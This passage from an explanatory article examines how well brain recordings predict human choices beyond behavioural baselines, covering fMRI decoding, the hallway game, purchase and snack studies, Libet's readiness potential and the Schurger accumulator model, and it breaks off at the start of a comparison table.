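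These scores suggest that the last press alone is a modest baseline, although they do not transfer directly to the scanner, where people pressed about once every 20 or 30 seconds and nobody asked them to be random. Allefeld and colleagues found that a model using at least the last two choices best described the sequences of most participants. In the arithmetic task, people were even more likely to switch if they had just made the same choice twice. A predictor that used the whole sequence might therefore do better than 62% or 64%, although with only about 100 choices per person it would have little data to learn from.

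### Was the decoder detecting the last press?

The brain decoder and the history rule can have similar scores without using the same information. For them to use the same information, activity from the last press would have to linger in the brain until the next one, and the decoder would have to detect it. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) calls this the spillover model.

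The timing seems to count against a carry-over from the previous press. Soon reported that the decoders first succeeded more than 17 seconds after that press, and that accuracy rose with time since it. Accuracy also returned to chance before the next trial began, when lingering activity should have been strongest. Lages and Jaworska had conceded that this pattern seemed to contradict a carry-over. But Lages and colleagues replied that information about the last press could disappear and return if people recall what they did last just before they choose again.

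Arithmetic gives another check. Let a be the accuracy with which a decoder identifies the previous press, and p the accuracy with which the previous press predicts the next. A forecast of the next press is right if both steps are right, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel:

accuracy = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

With p = 0.63, this becomes 0.37 + 0.26a. Decoding the last press perfectly would therefore give only 63% accuracy, and reaching 60% requires a = 0.23 / 0.26, or about 0.88. Reaching Bode's 57% would require a to be about 0.77, if those volunteers were equally predictable. An accuracy of 88% is implausible for a press more than 17 seconds old, because decoding from the motor cortex identified the hand less than 80% of the time just after it had moved. Soon and colleagues made the same argument in words, writing that the decoder would need "incredible precision".

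The formula assumes that the decoder's errors are unrelated to whether the person follows the habit on that occasion, which might well be false. Suppose a person recalls the last press on 26% of occasions and then always switches, but otherwise chooses at random. The overall switching rate is 0.26 + 0.74/2 = 63%, as before. Suppose also that the decoder can detect the last press only when the person recalls it. If it is 88% accurate on those occasions and guesses on the rest, it would predict 60% of the next presses, even though its overall accuracy for the last press would be just 60%.

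The formula describes single presses, but the scanning studies tested averages. Among the left presses in a run, about 63% follow a right press and 37% follow a left one, and the reverse is true for right presses. Averaging therefore shrinks the trace of the previous press to 26% of its size, but averaging five presses also cuts the noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from press to press, a decoder could score 60% on the averages with a trace that identifies the previous hand on only 68% of single presses. That is still high for such an old trace, but much less implausible than 88%.

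A direct test avoids most of these assumptions. Soon and colleagues reran their original analysis with the labels shifted by one trial, so the decoder had to identify the previous choice from the same brain activity. Under the spillover model, it should identify the previous choice more accurately than it predicts the next one. With the trace just described, the shifted decoder would score about 86% on the averages, because every press in an average would carry the same trace. Even in the example of occasional recall, it should be as accurate as the original.

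The shifted labels gave no significant result in any of the regions, for either the button presses or the arithmetic. When the researchers pooled the regions, accuracy was significantly higher with the original labels. That comparison somewhat favoured the original labels, since the regions were the ones where the original analysis had already succeeded. But this bias cannot explain why the shifted labels gave no significant result if a trace of the previous choice was strong enough to produce the whole effect.

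The test makes it very unlikely that the 60% accuracy came entirely from leftover activity, but it cannot exclude a small contribution. Leftover activity that on its own would raise accuracy from 50% to 51% would give only about 54% with shifted labels, which a study of 12 people could easily miss.

### Whether the recordings would improve the forecast

A brain signal can reflect the coming choice and still add nothing to a record of past choices. Suppose a person half-consciously reasons "I pressed left last time, so I'll press right this time", and the brain then prepares a right press. A decoder that detects this preparation is detecting the next press, not the previous one. If it is correct 60% of the time, shifting the labels would reduce its accuracy to about 53%, close to what the reanalysis found. But whenever habit decides the choice in this way, anyone with a list of the earlier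 presses could make the same prediction. Soon and colleagues accept that some link of this kind between successive choices must exist, because the brain activity before one choice develops out of the activity that followed the previous one.

Neither group measured how much the scans improve prediction by comparing a model that uses both previous choices and brain data with one that uses previous choices alone. Lages and Jaworska had no brain recordings, and Soon and colleagues tested the two sets of labels separately.

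The result of that comparison could disappoint even if the brain signal were entirely new information. Suppose the history rule is right for 64% of presses and the decoder for 60%, with unrelated errors. They agree on

0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 52.8%

of presses, and when they agree they are right 73% of the time. When they disagree, the history rule is right 54% of the time, so the best policy is to follow it. The combined forecast then always matches the history rule, and its accuracy remains 64%. By that measure the added value is zero.

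The recordings would still improve the probabilities. Instead of always giving 64%, a forecaster could give 73% on some presses and 54% on others, and the Brier score would fall from 0.230 to 0.222. Accuracy could rise only if the decoder's evidence were sometimes strong enough to reverse the history rule's prediction. A comparison should therefore report a probability score as well as accuracy.

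Even this example favors the decoder, because the published 60% applies to averages of presses, while the history rule's 64% applies to single presses. Under the same assumptions about noise as before, a signal that gives 60% on averages of five presses would predict only about 55% of single presses. Allefeld and colleagues also warn against comparing the two kinds of accuracy directly.

Lages and colleagues proposed a simpler check: training separate decoders for presses that follow a left press and presses that follow a right one. Within each group the last press is always the same, so it cannot help the decoder predict the next one. If someone made 100 presses and switched 64% of the time, about 50 would follow a left press, 32 of them right and 18 left. Always predicting "right" would be correct for 64% of that group, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. A decoder would need a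 balanced accuracy above 50% to show that it had used something other than the last press, though that could still be the press before last.

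## Whether brain signals add to what the options already reveal

A person's earlier choices are a natural baseline when the options are equally good, like two identical buttons. When one option is better, the options themselves help to predict the choice. In the card game that Vanderbilt University describes, eleven patients saw one playing card, guessed whether a hidden card was higher or lower, and bet either $5 or $20. With an ordinary 52-card deck and aces high, a visible two makes "higher" right 94% of the time (48 of the 51 remaining cards). A visible eight makes either guess right only 47% of the time. Most people would surely bet more on the two. Anyone who saw the card could therefore predict many of the bets, and so could a decoder that detected only which card the patient was looking at.

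Brain recordings contain information about the options. Ma (2026), in *High-frequency broadband activity in a distributed set of regions encodes subjective value*, used electrodes inside the skull to record people making risky choices. Fast electrical activity in several regions, including the side of the prefrontal cortex, tracked how much the person valued the offer and how hard the choice was. A decoder trained on such signals may predict choices because it detects the offer.

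### The test of added value

To measure added value, researchers need a baseline model that uses everything someone could know without the recording: the options, the person's stated preferences and their past behaviour. For a game in which a player decides whether to enter a hallway with treasure chests and bombs, it could be

log [P(enter) / P(skip)] = a + b₁ × chests + b₂ × bombs + b₃ × stated liking for risk + b₄ × last choice,

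where a and the b's are numbers that a computer fits to the player's choices. The full model has the same terms plus c × brain signal. Researchers fit both models to the same training choices and score both on the same held-out choices.

Suppose a player faces 200 held-out hallways, half with good odds and half with bad odds. She enters 75 of the 100 good ones and 25 of the 100 bad ones. A baseline model that predicts "enter" for every good hallway and "skip" for every bad one is correct 150 times, or 75%. Suppose also that an "odds decoder" perfectly detects from her brain activity whether the odds are good, but detects nothing else. It also predicts 75% of her choices, which is far above the chance level of 50%, and shuffling the labels would almost never produce a score that high. But its output is the same for all 100 good hallways, so it cannot help identify the 25 that she skips. Adding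 it to the baseline model leaves the score at 150.

A decoder that is useless on its own can do much better when combined with the odds. For example, a burst of brain activity might tend to appear when she is about to go against the odds. It might precede 15 of her 25 decisions to skip a good hallway and 15 of her 25 decisions to enter a bad one, but only 10 of the 150 choices in which she follows the odds (five entries and five skips). The burst alone does not help predict whether she will enter, because it precedes 20 entries and 20 skips. A model that also uses the odds can reverse its prediction whenever the burst appears, which corrects 30 errors and introduces 10.

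| Model | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Odds only | 150 | 75% |
| Odds decoder only | 150 | 75% |
| Odds plus odds decoder | 150 | 75% |
| Burst only | 100 | 50% |
| Odds plus burst | 170 | 85% |

Added value is harder to establish than above-chance accuracy, because only the choices on which the two models disagree provide evidence. Suppose that, in another set of 200 choices, the full model is right and the baseline wrong 20 times, and the reverse happens 12 times. The added value is (20 − 12) / 200, or four percentage points. If the two models were equally good, the full model would be right in at least 20 of the 32 disagreements about one time in nine. So 200 choices are too few to confirm a gain of four points, although they are plenty to show that 75% accuracy exceeds 50%.

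A permutation test does not replace this comparison. *Investigating the Neural Bases of Risky Decision Making Using Multi-Voxel Pattern Analysis* reports that fMRI patterns from 133 people distinguished risky choices from certain ones with 70.3% accuracy (p < 0.001, from 1,000 permutations). Shuffling the choice labels breaks their link to both brain activity and the options, so a decoder that detected only the options would also pass the test. The result shows that the patterns contained information related to the choice, but that information may not add to what the options already reveal.

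The baseline must also describe the options well. Suppose a player ignores bombs until there are four, then always refuses. A baseline that subtracts the same amount for every bomb will get some of her choices wrong, and a brain signal of alarm at the fourth bomb will seem to improve the predictions. Giving the baseline a separate term for "four bombs or more" would remove that advantage without any change to the recordings.

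### Treasure, bombs and six patients

The six patients with implanted electrodes played the hallway game in a study that Clara Starkweather and colleagues published in *Nature Neuroscience* in September 2026. According to Nautilus, players lost a point for every bomb that exploded, but some of the lit bombs never went off. Players collected rubies from the chests and could skip any hallway they disliked.

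Antipov (2026) gives the main results in *Оказывается, наш мозг спорит сам с собой перед рискованным выбором*, a report on a Russian technology news site. Before a risky choice, activity rose in the part of the orbitofrontal cortex nearer the middle of the head and fell in the part further out. Before a refusal, the pattern reversed. The brain switched between these two states instead of moving gradually towards one, and each state lasted about 72 milliseconds on average. The choice was easiest to predict from activity in the last 600 milliseconds before the response, and the average accuracy was 65.5%.

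If patients entered and skipped hallways equally often, and the decoder was equally accurate for both choices, its 65.5% accuracy amounts to about 0.07 bits of information per choice. If they entered two-thirds of the hallways, always predicting "enter" would have been slightly more accurate than the decoder. Antipov does not say how often the patients entered, or how well the bombs and chests alone would have predicted their choices.

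In one analysis, the researchers did account for how attractive each hallway's reward was and how large its possible loss was. Antipov reports that activity before risky choices still differed from activity before refusals, which is evidence that the signal reflected more than the offer. The imaginary odds decoder would have failed this test, because its output is the same for all hallways with the same odds. But the researchers applied this control to the differences in activity, not to the 65.5% forecast accuracy. A signal can differ reliably between entering and skipping the same kind of hallway and still be too weak to change many predictions.

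Whether brain signals add anything also depends on which choices the decoder got right. Nautilus describes an easy hallway as one full of treasure with no bombs, where the "go" signal won very quickly. An observer could predict without a recording that a player would enter it. In a hard hallway, treasure and bombs were evenly matched, and the signals alternated before one prevailed. The decoder's average accuracy of 65.5% could be the same for both kinds. If half the hallways were easy, it could also reflect 81% accuracy for the easy ones and 50% for the hard ones, and the decoder would then fail where the options leave the choice open. Neither Nautilus nor Antipov gives separate figures. Antipov reports more frequent switching in hard choices, which could make them harder to forecast. If each state lasts about 72 milliseconds, roughly seven could occur in half a second, so the first might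 be a poor guide to the last.

News coverage leaves out most of this. UCSF announced that brain activity "can predict a risky decision", which is true in that the decoder beat chance. Vazquez (2026), in *Investigadores de EU logran predecir las decisiones humanas medio segundo antes*, wrote that it is possible to predict every choice half a second ahead, but a decoder with 65.5% accuracy gets about one choice in three wrong. *面对选择，大脑是如何拍板的* (2026), on the Beijing news site 千龙网, reported that scientists could foresee a player's decision from the pattern of brain activity alone. This suggests that the recording was necessary, but only a comparison with predictions based on the contents of the hallways could show that. Nautilus was more careful, writing that the researchers could "often" predict the choice.

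### Purchases and snacks

Shopping is a good test because researchers can ask people how much they like a product and what they would pay for it. Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, scanned people with fMRI while they decided whether to buy products at given prices. Products that people liked activated the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to expected rewards. Excessive prices activated the insula, a region associated with expected losses, and reduced activity in the middle of the prefrontal cortex. Activity in each of these regions helped predict whether people then bought the product, even after accounting for what they said about it.

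This compares brain data with stated preferences, which few decoding studies do. But accuracy on this task is hard to interpret without the base rate. People bought 29.6% of the products on average, according to the supplement by Knutson and colleagues, so always predicting "no purchase" would be right about 70% of the time. Purchase rates also varied by product. 37% of people bought a digital music player at $16, while 11.4% bought a water purifier at $9. A baseline for a new shopper should therefore include how often other people bought the same product.

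To predict "over and above" the ratings, a brain signal needs a coefficient that remains clearly different from zero when the ratings are in the same model. A signal can meet this test with almost no gain in accuracy. Suppose the ratings give a shopper a 30% chance of buying a product, and each standard deviation of extra brain activity multiplies the odds by 1.2. Activity one standard deviation above average raises the chance to 34%, and activity one standard deviation below lowers it to 26%, so the prediction is "no purchase" either way. The signal would have to be more than four standard deviations above average to raise the chance above 50%. With enough trials, researchers could show that the coefficient differs from zero, even though the signal would change the prediction only for products whose chance of purchase was already near 50%.

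A brain signal may also help simply because ratings are imprecise. *Neural mechanisms of credit card spending*, a later study with the same shopping task, describes activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that predicts purchases from the moment the price appears. This activity also correlates with consumer surplus, the amount a person says they would pay minus the price. If the scan and the rating are two noisy measurements of the same preference, combining them will predict better than either one. The scan would then help a forecaster, but asking the shopper a second time might help just as much for far less money.

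Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tried to predict choices from scans of people who were not choosing anything. Volunteers looked at pictures of 100 snacks in an fMRI scanner. They learned only afterwards that they would choose one snack from each of 50 pairs and receive one of the snacks they chose. For each person, the researchers trained a model on 48 pairs, used it to predict the choices in the other two, and repeated this with different pairs.

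The models did significantly better than 50% for just over half of the volunteers, and in that group they were right 68.2% of the time. This figure is high partly because it excludes the volunteers whose models didn't pass the significance test. With 50 pairs, a model needs at least 32 correct predictions, or 64%, to pass a binomial test at the 5% level, so the models that pass must average at least 64%. If the models for everyone else scored 50%, the average for all volunteers would be about 59%.

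Smith and colleagues focused more on calibration. The models' predicted probabilities implied an accuracy of 72.9%, which was overconfident by about five percentage points. When the predicted probability of a choice rose by ten points, its actual frequency rose by about eight. This relationship did not come only from pairs in which everybody strongly preferred the same snack, which somewhat eases the worry that the models were detecting which snacks are popular.

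The volunteers also rated how much they liked each snack, so an obvious baseline would be to always predict the snack with the higher rating, without using any brain data. Smith and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much the brain data would add to such reports. The ratings also came after the choices, and people may rate a snack more highly because they have just chosen it. A fair baseline would use ratings from before the choices, although asking for them might alert people to the task that follows. The study does show that brain responses recorded when people are not making choices contain information about their later choices.

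### When there are no choices to learn from

The best argument for using brain data is that the baseline is sometimes poor. Economists usually predict what people will choose from what they chose in similar situations, but similar situations do not always exist. Smith and colleagues give the examples of pristine coastlines and biodiversity, which are not sold in shops. To find out how much people value them, researchers have to ask hypothetical questions, and the answers are biased because people overstate what they would pay and favour whichever option seems more virtuous. A brain response might be less affected by the wish to look good, and it might reflect automatic processes that people are unaware of and so cannot report. Researchers who try to forecast markets from the brain activity of a few people have similar hopes.

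An obvious objection is that nobody can check a forecast of a choice that people never make. Smith and colleagues reply that this is a problem with the application, not with brain data, since economists also extrapolate from ordinary choices to situations they cannot observe. They argue that if a relationship holds across many kinds of choice, including some close to the one of interest, researchers can be reasonably confident that it holds in a case they cannot check. The reply is fair, but its condition is demanding. Snacks are only one kind of choice, and predicting them accurately does not show that a model can estimate how much people value a coastline.

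Even without past choices, scans can be compared with other predictors. Researchers can correct hypothetical answers for their usual bias by comparing them with real choices where both exist. They can also measure pupil size or the skin's electrical conductance, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge is easier than scanning. They chose fMRI because it covers the whole brain and so was more likely to capture something predictive, and they thought cheaper measures of the same responses might follow. Scans should improve on these alternatives in predicting known choices before anyone relies on scans to predict choices that have never been made.

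### Activity from before the options appear

A decoder's predictions cannot be based on the options if its data end before the options appear. *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum*, a 2013 study by Uri Maoz and colleagues, used this design with three monkeys. On each trial, a monkey looked at a target on the left or right of a screen to choose between a small drink of juice and a larger one that usually came later. The researchers randomised the delays and the side on which each option appeared. They counted how often a single neuron fired in the 1.5 seconds before the targets appeared and used the count to predict which side the monkey would look at.

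Their measure, the proportion explained, rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect prediction is 1, much as Gerrity and colleagues did with balanced accuracy. If a monkey looks left 65% of the time and a neuron's activity predicts 75% of the monkey's choices correctly, the proportion explained is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.29.

The results depended on how evenly matched the drinks were. Maoz and colleagues judged this from the monkey's own behaviour, calling a choice undetermined if it took the small drink between 35% and 65% of the time when offered that pair of delays. In the prefrontal cortex, 29 of 105 neurons predicted the side significantly better than chance for undetermined choices. Their average scores were:

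| How far the options determined the choice | How often the monkey took its preferred drink | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | under 65% | 0.16 |
| Weakly determined | 65–75% | 0.03 |
| Strongly determined | over 75% | 0.01 |
| Monkey told which target to choose | no free choice | −0.005 |

If left and right are equally likely, a score of 0.16 corresponds to 58% accuracy. That is probably an overestimate, because the researchers selected the 29 neurons for their success on these same undetermined choices. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Of all 105 neurons, 69 scored above the median of their own shuffled data, while chance alone would produce about 52. The activity also probably doesn't reflect earlier choices, since the researchers found no correlation between an undetermined choice and any of the ten before it.

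Another 12 of 118 neurons predicted whether the monkey would take the large or the small drink, and their average score for undetermined choices was higher, at 0.37. This result is weaker than it looks, because about six neurons would have passed the test by chance.

Maoz and colleagues suggest that background activity in the brain acts as a tie-breaker, giving one side a slight advantage that decides the choice only when the drinks are almost equally attractive. This would limit how much the activity adds to a prediction. In a typical session, about 32 of 180 free choices were undetermined, so an improvement of eight percentage points on those would raise accuracy over the whole session by about 1.4 points. The added value would be even smaller, because the eight points are a gain over guessing the side, and a model that knew the drinks and the delays would already do somewhat better than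 guessing. Recording many neurons at once might improve the prediction, since these scores come from one neuron at a time.

In 2019 Maoz and another group of colleagues compared arbitrary and consequential choices in people. Volunteers wearing EEG caps pressed a button to choose between two charities. In consequential trials, their choice could determine which charity received $1,000. In arbitrary trials, both charities would receive $500 whichever button they pressed. The slow electrical build-up that Libet had studied appeared before arbitrary presses but was absent, or nearly absent, before consequential ones. The volunteers had rated the charities beforehand, and these ratings predicted their consequential choices much better than their arbitrary ones. So the brain signal was strongest where the stated preferences were least informative, much as in the monkeys. A decoder that relied on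 this build-up to detect a coming press might work well for arbitrary choices but fail for consequential ones.

### Stronger baselines from behaviour

If people combine treasure, bombs and ratings in complicated ways, a baseline with only a few terms for them is easy to beat. Researchers can now use a much stronger baseline, Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025. They took an existing language model and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. Centaur receives a description of the task, the options and what the participant has done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next response. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data more accurately than the specialised models that psychologists had designed for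 those tasks.

Critics have mostly questioned whether Centaur explains human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it can perform far better than any human on memory tasks, which a model of the human mind should not do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks and found that Centaur often still predicted the responses that fitted the original instructions. It may therefore rely more on regularities in the sequences of responses than on an understanding of the task.

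These objections matter less for a baseline, which has to predict choices and need not explain them. A baseline should use regularities in earlier responses so that their predictive value isn't credited to brain data. But Liu and Ding's result raises a concern about new tasks. If Centaur has learned how people usually respond in a familiar kind of experiment, it could be a weak baseline for an unusual game, and the brain data would then seem to add more than they do. Researchers should compare it with a simple model fitted to the game itself and use whichever predicts better. Centaur also builds on a language model from 2024, and later models may well provide stronger baselines.

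For the hallway game, the comparison would be straightforward. Researchers could describe each hallway and the patient's earlier choices to Centaur, take its probability of "enter", and fit

log [P(enter) / P(skip)] = a + b × (Centaur's log-odds) + c × brain signal

to the training choices, once with the brain signal and once without it. If the version with the signal predicted held-out choices better, especially in hallways where Centaur's probability was close to 50%, the electrodes would have supplied something that the game and the player's past behaviour had not.

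## How far ahead of a decision the signal appears

A brain signal can predict a decision better than every baseline and still come too late to be useful. Published lead times range from half a second in the hallway game to 11 seconds in a study of mental imagery, with seven seconds in the scanning study by Soon and colleagues. These figures are hard to compare because researchers start and end the interval at different events.

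Some researchers measure the lead time from the onset of the signal, when brain activity first departs from its usual level, although a decoder can't predict the decision until it has all its data. Some measure it to the moment when people say they decided, and others to the movement.

### Libet's experiment

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that the voltage over the brain's motor areas slowly becomes more negative before people move of their own accord. This build-up, called the readiness potential, is hard to see in the EEG from a single movement, so researchers align many recordings to the time of movement and average them. In the average, it may begin a second or more before the movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene point out in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012) that the volunteers in 1965 had to leave roughly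 15 to 25 seconds between movements. Some of the build-up may therefore have come from keeping track of time.

In Libet's 1983 experiment, volunteers made one wrist movement per trial, and Libet told them not to plan when to make it. They watched a spot circle a dial once every 2.56 seconds and reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the wrist moved, and the urge came about 200 milliseconds before, a gap of 350 milliseconds (Shepherd, 2015, *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*). Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain starts to prepare a movement before the person is aware of deciding on it.

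The 550 and 350 millisecond figures are not forecast lead times, because a decoder cannot recognise a slow build-up the instant it begins. If it needed 300 milliseconds of signal, it could predict the movement at most 250 milliseconds ahead and the reported urge at most 50 milliseconds ahead. The onset of an average also depends on the earliest trials in it. If the build-up began 900 milliseconds before a third of the movements and 300 milliseconds before the rest, the average would start to change 900 milliseconds ahead, even though most movements had no build-up at that point.

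### Reports read off a clock

The 350-millisecond figure also depends on how well people notice an urge, remember where the spot was and report it. When Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task, their volunteers placed the urge 152 milliseconds before the movement on average, close to earlier results. This agreement shows that the method is fairly consistent, but the reported times could still be wrong.

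A 2009 experiment by William Banks and Eve Isham gives one reason to doubt people's reports of when they decided. Banks and Isham played a beep just after people pressed a button, and the later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press. The beep came after the decision, so it could not have changed when they decided. People therefore seem to infer the time of a decision partly from when they appear to have acted.

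Estimates of when people become aware of an intention to move depend on how awareness is measured. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a 2013 review, lists a method in which researchers interrupt people at unpredictable moments and use their answers to estimate when the intention began. With this method, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett placed the intention about 1.4 seconds before the movement, more than a second earlier than people report with Libet's clock. The review concludes that the various brain and awareness measures probably capture different stages of a decision.

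It is also unclear whether an urge is a decision. Shepherd recounts the philosopher Alfred Mele's argument that people may feel an urge, then form an intention, and then move, all within 200 milliseconds. If so, they decided after the moment they reported, and the signal came more than 350 milliseconds before the decision. But the signal might then reflect only an approaching urge. Han-Gue Jo and colleagues studied one expert meditator whose readiness potential appeared before the urge as usual, but who could wait up to three seconds before moving.

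### A build-up that noise could produce

Schurger and colleagues proposed that much of the build-up is ordinary fluctuation in brain activity, which looks like preparation because researchers average backwards from the movement. Their model has a single quantity, x, which stands for activity in the motor system. A movement begins when x reaches a threshold. In each short time step Δt, x changes according to

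x(t + Δt) = x(t) + [I − k·x(t)]·Δt + c·√Δt·ξ.

I is a constant push towards moving, which represents the instruction to move at some point. The leak, k, pulls x back more strongly the higher x rises. The last term is noise. At each step, ξ is a new random number drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and c sets the size of the noise. This model is called a leaky stochastic accumulator. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* describes it as a biased Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process.

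This example uses I = 10, k = 0.5, c = 10, a threshold of 30 and steps of half a second. Without noise, x would settle at I/k = 20 and no movement would ever happen. The noise typically adds or subtracts about 7 per step. If x starts at 20 and the first noise term is −4, x falls to 16. The push (10) now exceeds the leak (0.5 × 16 = 8), so together they add (10 − 8) × 0.5 = 1. If the next noise term is +6, x becomes 16 + 1 + 6 = 23. With further noise of +3, −5, +8 and +6, x goes to 25, 19, 27 and finally 31, which crosses the threshold and starts a movement.

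The table lines up this run and three others, also with invented noise, on the moment when x reaches the threshold:

| Time before crossing | 2.5 s | 2 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 16 | 23 | 25 | 19 | 27 | 31 |
| Run 2 | 21 | 14 | 12 | 20 | 22 | 31 |
| Run 3 | 12 | 18 | 17 | 24 | 21 | 32 |
| Run 4 | 19 | 13 | 22 | 25 | 26 | 30 |
| Average | 17 | 17 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 31 |

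The average starts to climb about two seconds before the crossing, although nothing special happens in the model at that time. We lined up the runs at the moment they crossed the threshold, so they all end there. Because x changes gradually, it tends to be fairly high just before it crosses, while random ups and downs from earlier in the runs cancel out in the average.

The signal looks much less predictive when we look forward in time. When x is at 25, the chance that it reaches 30 in the next half second is 19%, compared with 8% when x is at its resting level of 20. A high value therefore more than doubles the chance of a movement, but usually no movement follows. Run 1, for example, reached 25 and then fell back to 19, a false start that the average doesn't show.

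Schurger and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving, then used the same parameters to predict the average EEG of 14 people. The prediction accounted for 96% of the variation in the readiness potential from three seconds to 150 milliseconds before the movement. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone would be, because they did not adjust the parameters to fit the EEG. Schurger later replaced the model's memoryless noise with noise that is correlated over time, as real brain activity is (*Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, 2018).

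*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains that if the decision in this model is the threshold crossing itself, it happens about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report becoming aware of the decision. The earlier build-up then comes before any decision, conscious or unconscious.

### Why trials without a movement are needed

Both explanations predict a build-up before movements, so recordings time-locked to movements cannot easily separate them. Researchers also need to know what brain activity does when no movement follows. To investigate this, Schurger and colleagues had volunteers do Libet's task, but on some trials they played an unpredictable click, and the volunteers had to press the button as soon as they heard it. If activity fluctuates all the time, some clicks should come when it is already near the threshold, and people should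 respond to those clicks faster.

The researchers compared the fastest third of each person's responses with the slowest third. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative on the fast trials (p < 0.005). Participants did not expect the click, so this difference could not have come from preparing to respond to it.

However, some people may already have been preparing to press when the click came. Suppose that, without clicks, they would press every ten seconds on average and prepare for one second each time. About one click in ten would then come during preparation. If all of those clicks led to fast responses, those trials would make up about 30% of the fastest third, enough to produce some build-up in the average even if the other fast trials had none. The noise model correctly predicted the experiment's result, but the result does not show that preparation plays no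 part.

### The case for preparation

Researchers who see the build-up as preparation can cite how recordings vary from trial to trial. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target to appear on a screen and let them skip the wait whenever they liked. In another block of trials, people skipped only when instructed. The EEG became more similar across trials before both kinds of skip, but more so before self-initiated ones. A leaky accumulator model could reproduce this only if the researchers also assumed that its noise decreased before a self-initiated action. They concluded that a consistent process seems to precede such actions, which is hard to reconcile with a purely random threshold crossing.

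The constant push in the model could count as preparation. In the example above, it holds x at two-thirds of the threshold. Without it, x would hover around 0, about three standard deviations below the threshold, and movements would be rare. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, stress that the constant input and the fluctuations both contribute to the decision. So movements in the model are not purely random, although the noise largely determines their exact timing.

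Which side is right matters less for forecasting. Lavazza notes that the readiness potential would still be predictive on Schurger's account, because it precedes both the action and awareness of it. But the two accounts differ on how certain an early forecast could be. If the build-up is a fixed programme that always ends in movement, better recordings could make a forecast from its first stages nearly certain. If it is mostly noise, even a perfect recording of x at 25 would give only a probability, because the outcome depends on noise that has not happened yet.

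### Free and forced choices

*Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, a Melbourne study by Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), compares the build-up of brain activity before free and forced choices. The researchers recorded EEG from 49 adults who were collecting balloons for an imaginary party. On free trials, participants saw a two-coloured balloon and chose one of the colours, while on forced trials the balloon had only one colour. Participants pressed the same key with the right middle finger as soon as they had decided, and reported the colour afterwards. They took 1.10 seconds on average to press the key on free trials and 0.86 seconds on forced trials.

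The researchers measured a positive voltage over the back of the head that earlier work had linked to gathering evidence, and two signals of motor preparation over the left motor cortex. All three built up before the key press, and none differed reliably between free and forced choices just before it. The positive voltage rose more steeply for fast decisions than for slow ones but reached about the same level in both, as expected if evidence accumulates to a fixed threshold. The evidence is less clear for the same pattern in mu/beta activity, a rhythm that weakens before movement. For free choices, Fong and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the link between its slope and decision speed in the period they had planned to analyse, but the test statistic printed beside it, t = 1.47, corresponds to p = 0.14. The link did appear in a separate analysis of the whole period before the press.

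A similar build-up appears when only one colour is available, so a build-up before a free choice is not a sign that the brain has already chosen. The positive voltage appeared to begin at a similar point after the balloon came into view whether people decided quickly or slowly, so its lead time was longer for slow decisions. The readiness potential over the left motor cortex, by contrast, seemed to begin at a fairly constant interval before the press. The study included no attempt to predict which colour people would choose. It also doesn't settle the dispute about spontaneous movements, because everyone had a balloon to respond to.

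### How analysis can lengthen a lead time

The fMRI signal lags neural activity by four to five seconds, so an image taken six seconds before a press mainly reflects activity from ten or eleven seconds before it. A forecast based on that image still comes only six seconds before the press. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* reports that activity in sensory, association and motor regions increased several seconds before self-initiated movements.

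Correcting for the delay can also make late data look early. If researchers shift all image times back by five seconds, they label an image taken three seconds after a press as "two seconds before". That image may already include the first response to the press, so a decoder could identify which hand pressed and seem to have predicted the movement.

Filters cause a similar problem on a shorter timescale. To remove noise without delaying the signal, researchers often use filters that combine data from before and after each moment. The simplest is a centred average. With a one-second window, the value for 400 milliseconds before a press is an average of the data from 900 milliseconds before it to 100 milliseconds after. If the brain responds strongly to the press, a trace of that response will appear in this earlier value. Fong and colleagues estimated rhythmic activity with short waves. At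 8 hertz, the slowest frequency they analysed, these waves last about 0.6 seconds, so the estimate for 200 milliseconds before the key press draws slightly on the signal from after it. This matters little for comparing fast and slow decisions, but a forecast would need a filter that uses only past data.

When a decoder uses a sliding window, its lead time is the time between the end of the window and the decision. A decoder that uses data from three seconds to one second before a press therefore has a lead time of one second, although the result could also be labelled by the window's start (three seconds) or centre (two seconds).

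The choice of which result to report can also exaggerate the lead time. Suppose researchers test a decoder in 12 separate half-second windows covering the last six seconds before a decision, and information about the choice first appears two seconds before it. The first eight windows then contain no information about the choice. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in those eight windows is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. About a third of such studies would report too long a lead time, because the earliest success is what goes in the title. Correcting for the number of tests reduces this risk. Requiring several successful windows in a row, or repeating the test at the same moment in new people, would reduce it further.

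### Neurons, imagined patterns and a simulated car

The four studies below show how much the claims differ:

| Study | Recording | People | Outcome | Lead time before reported decision or intention | Accuracy |
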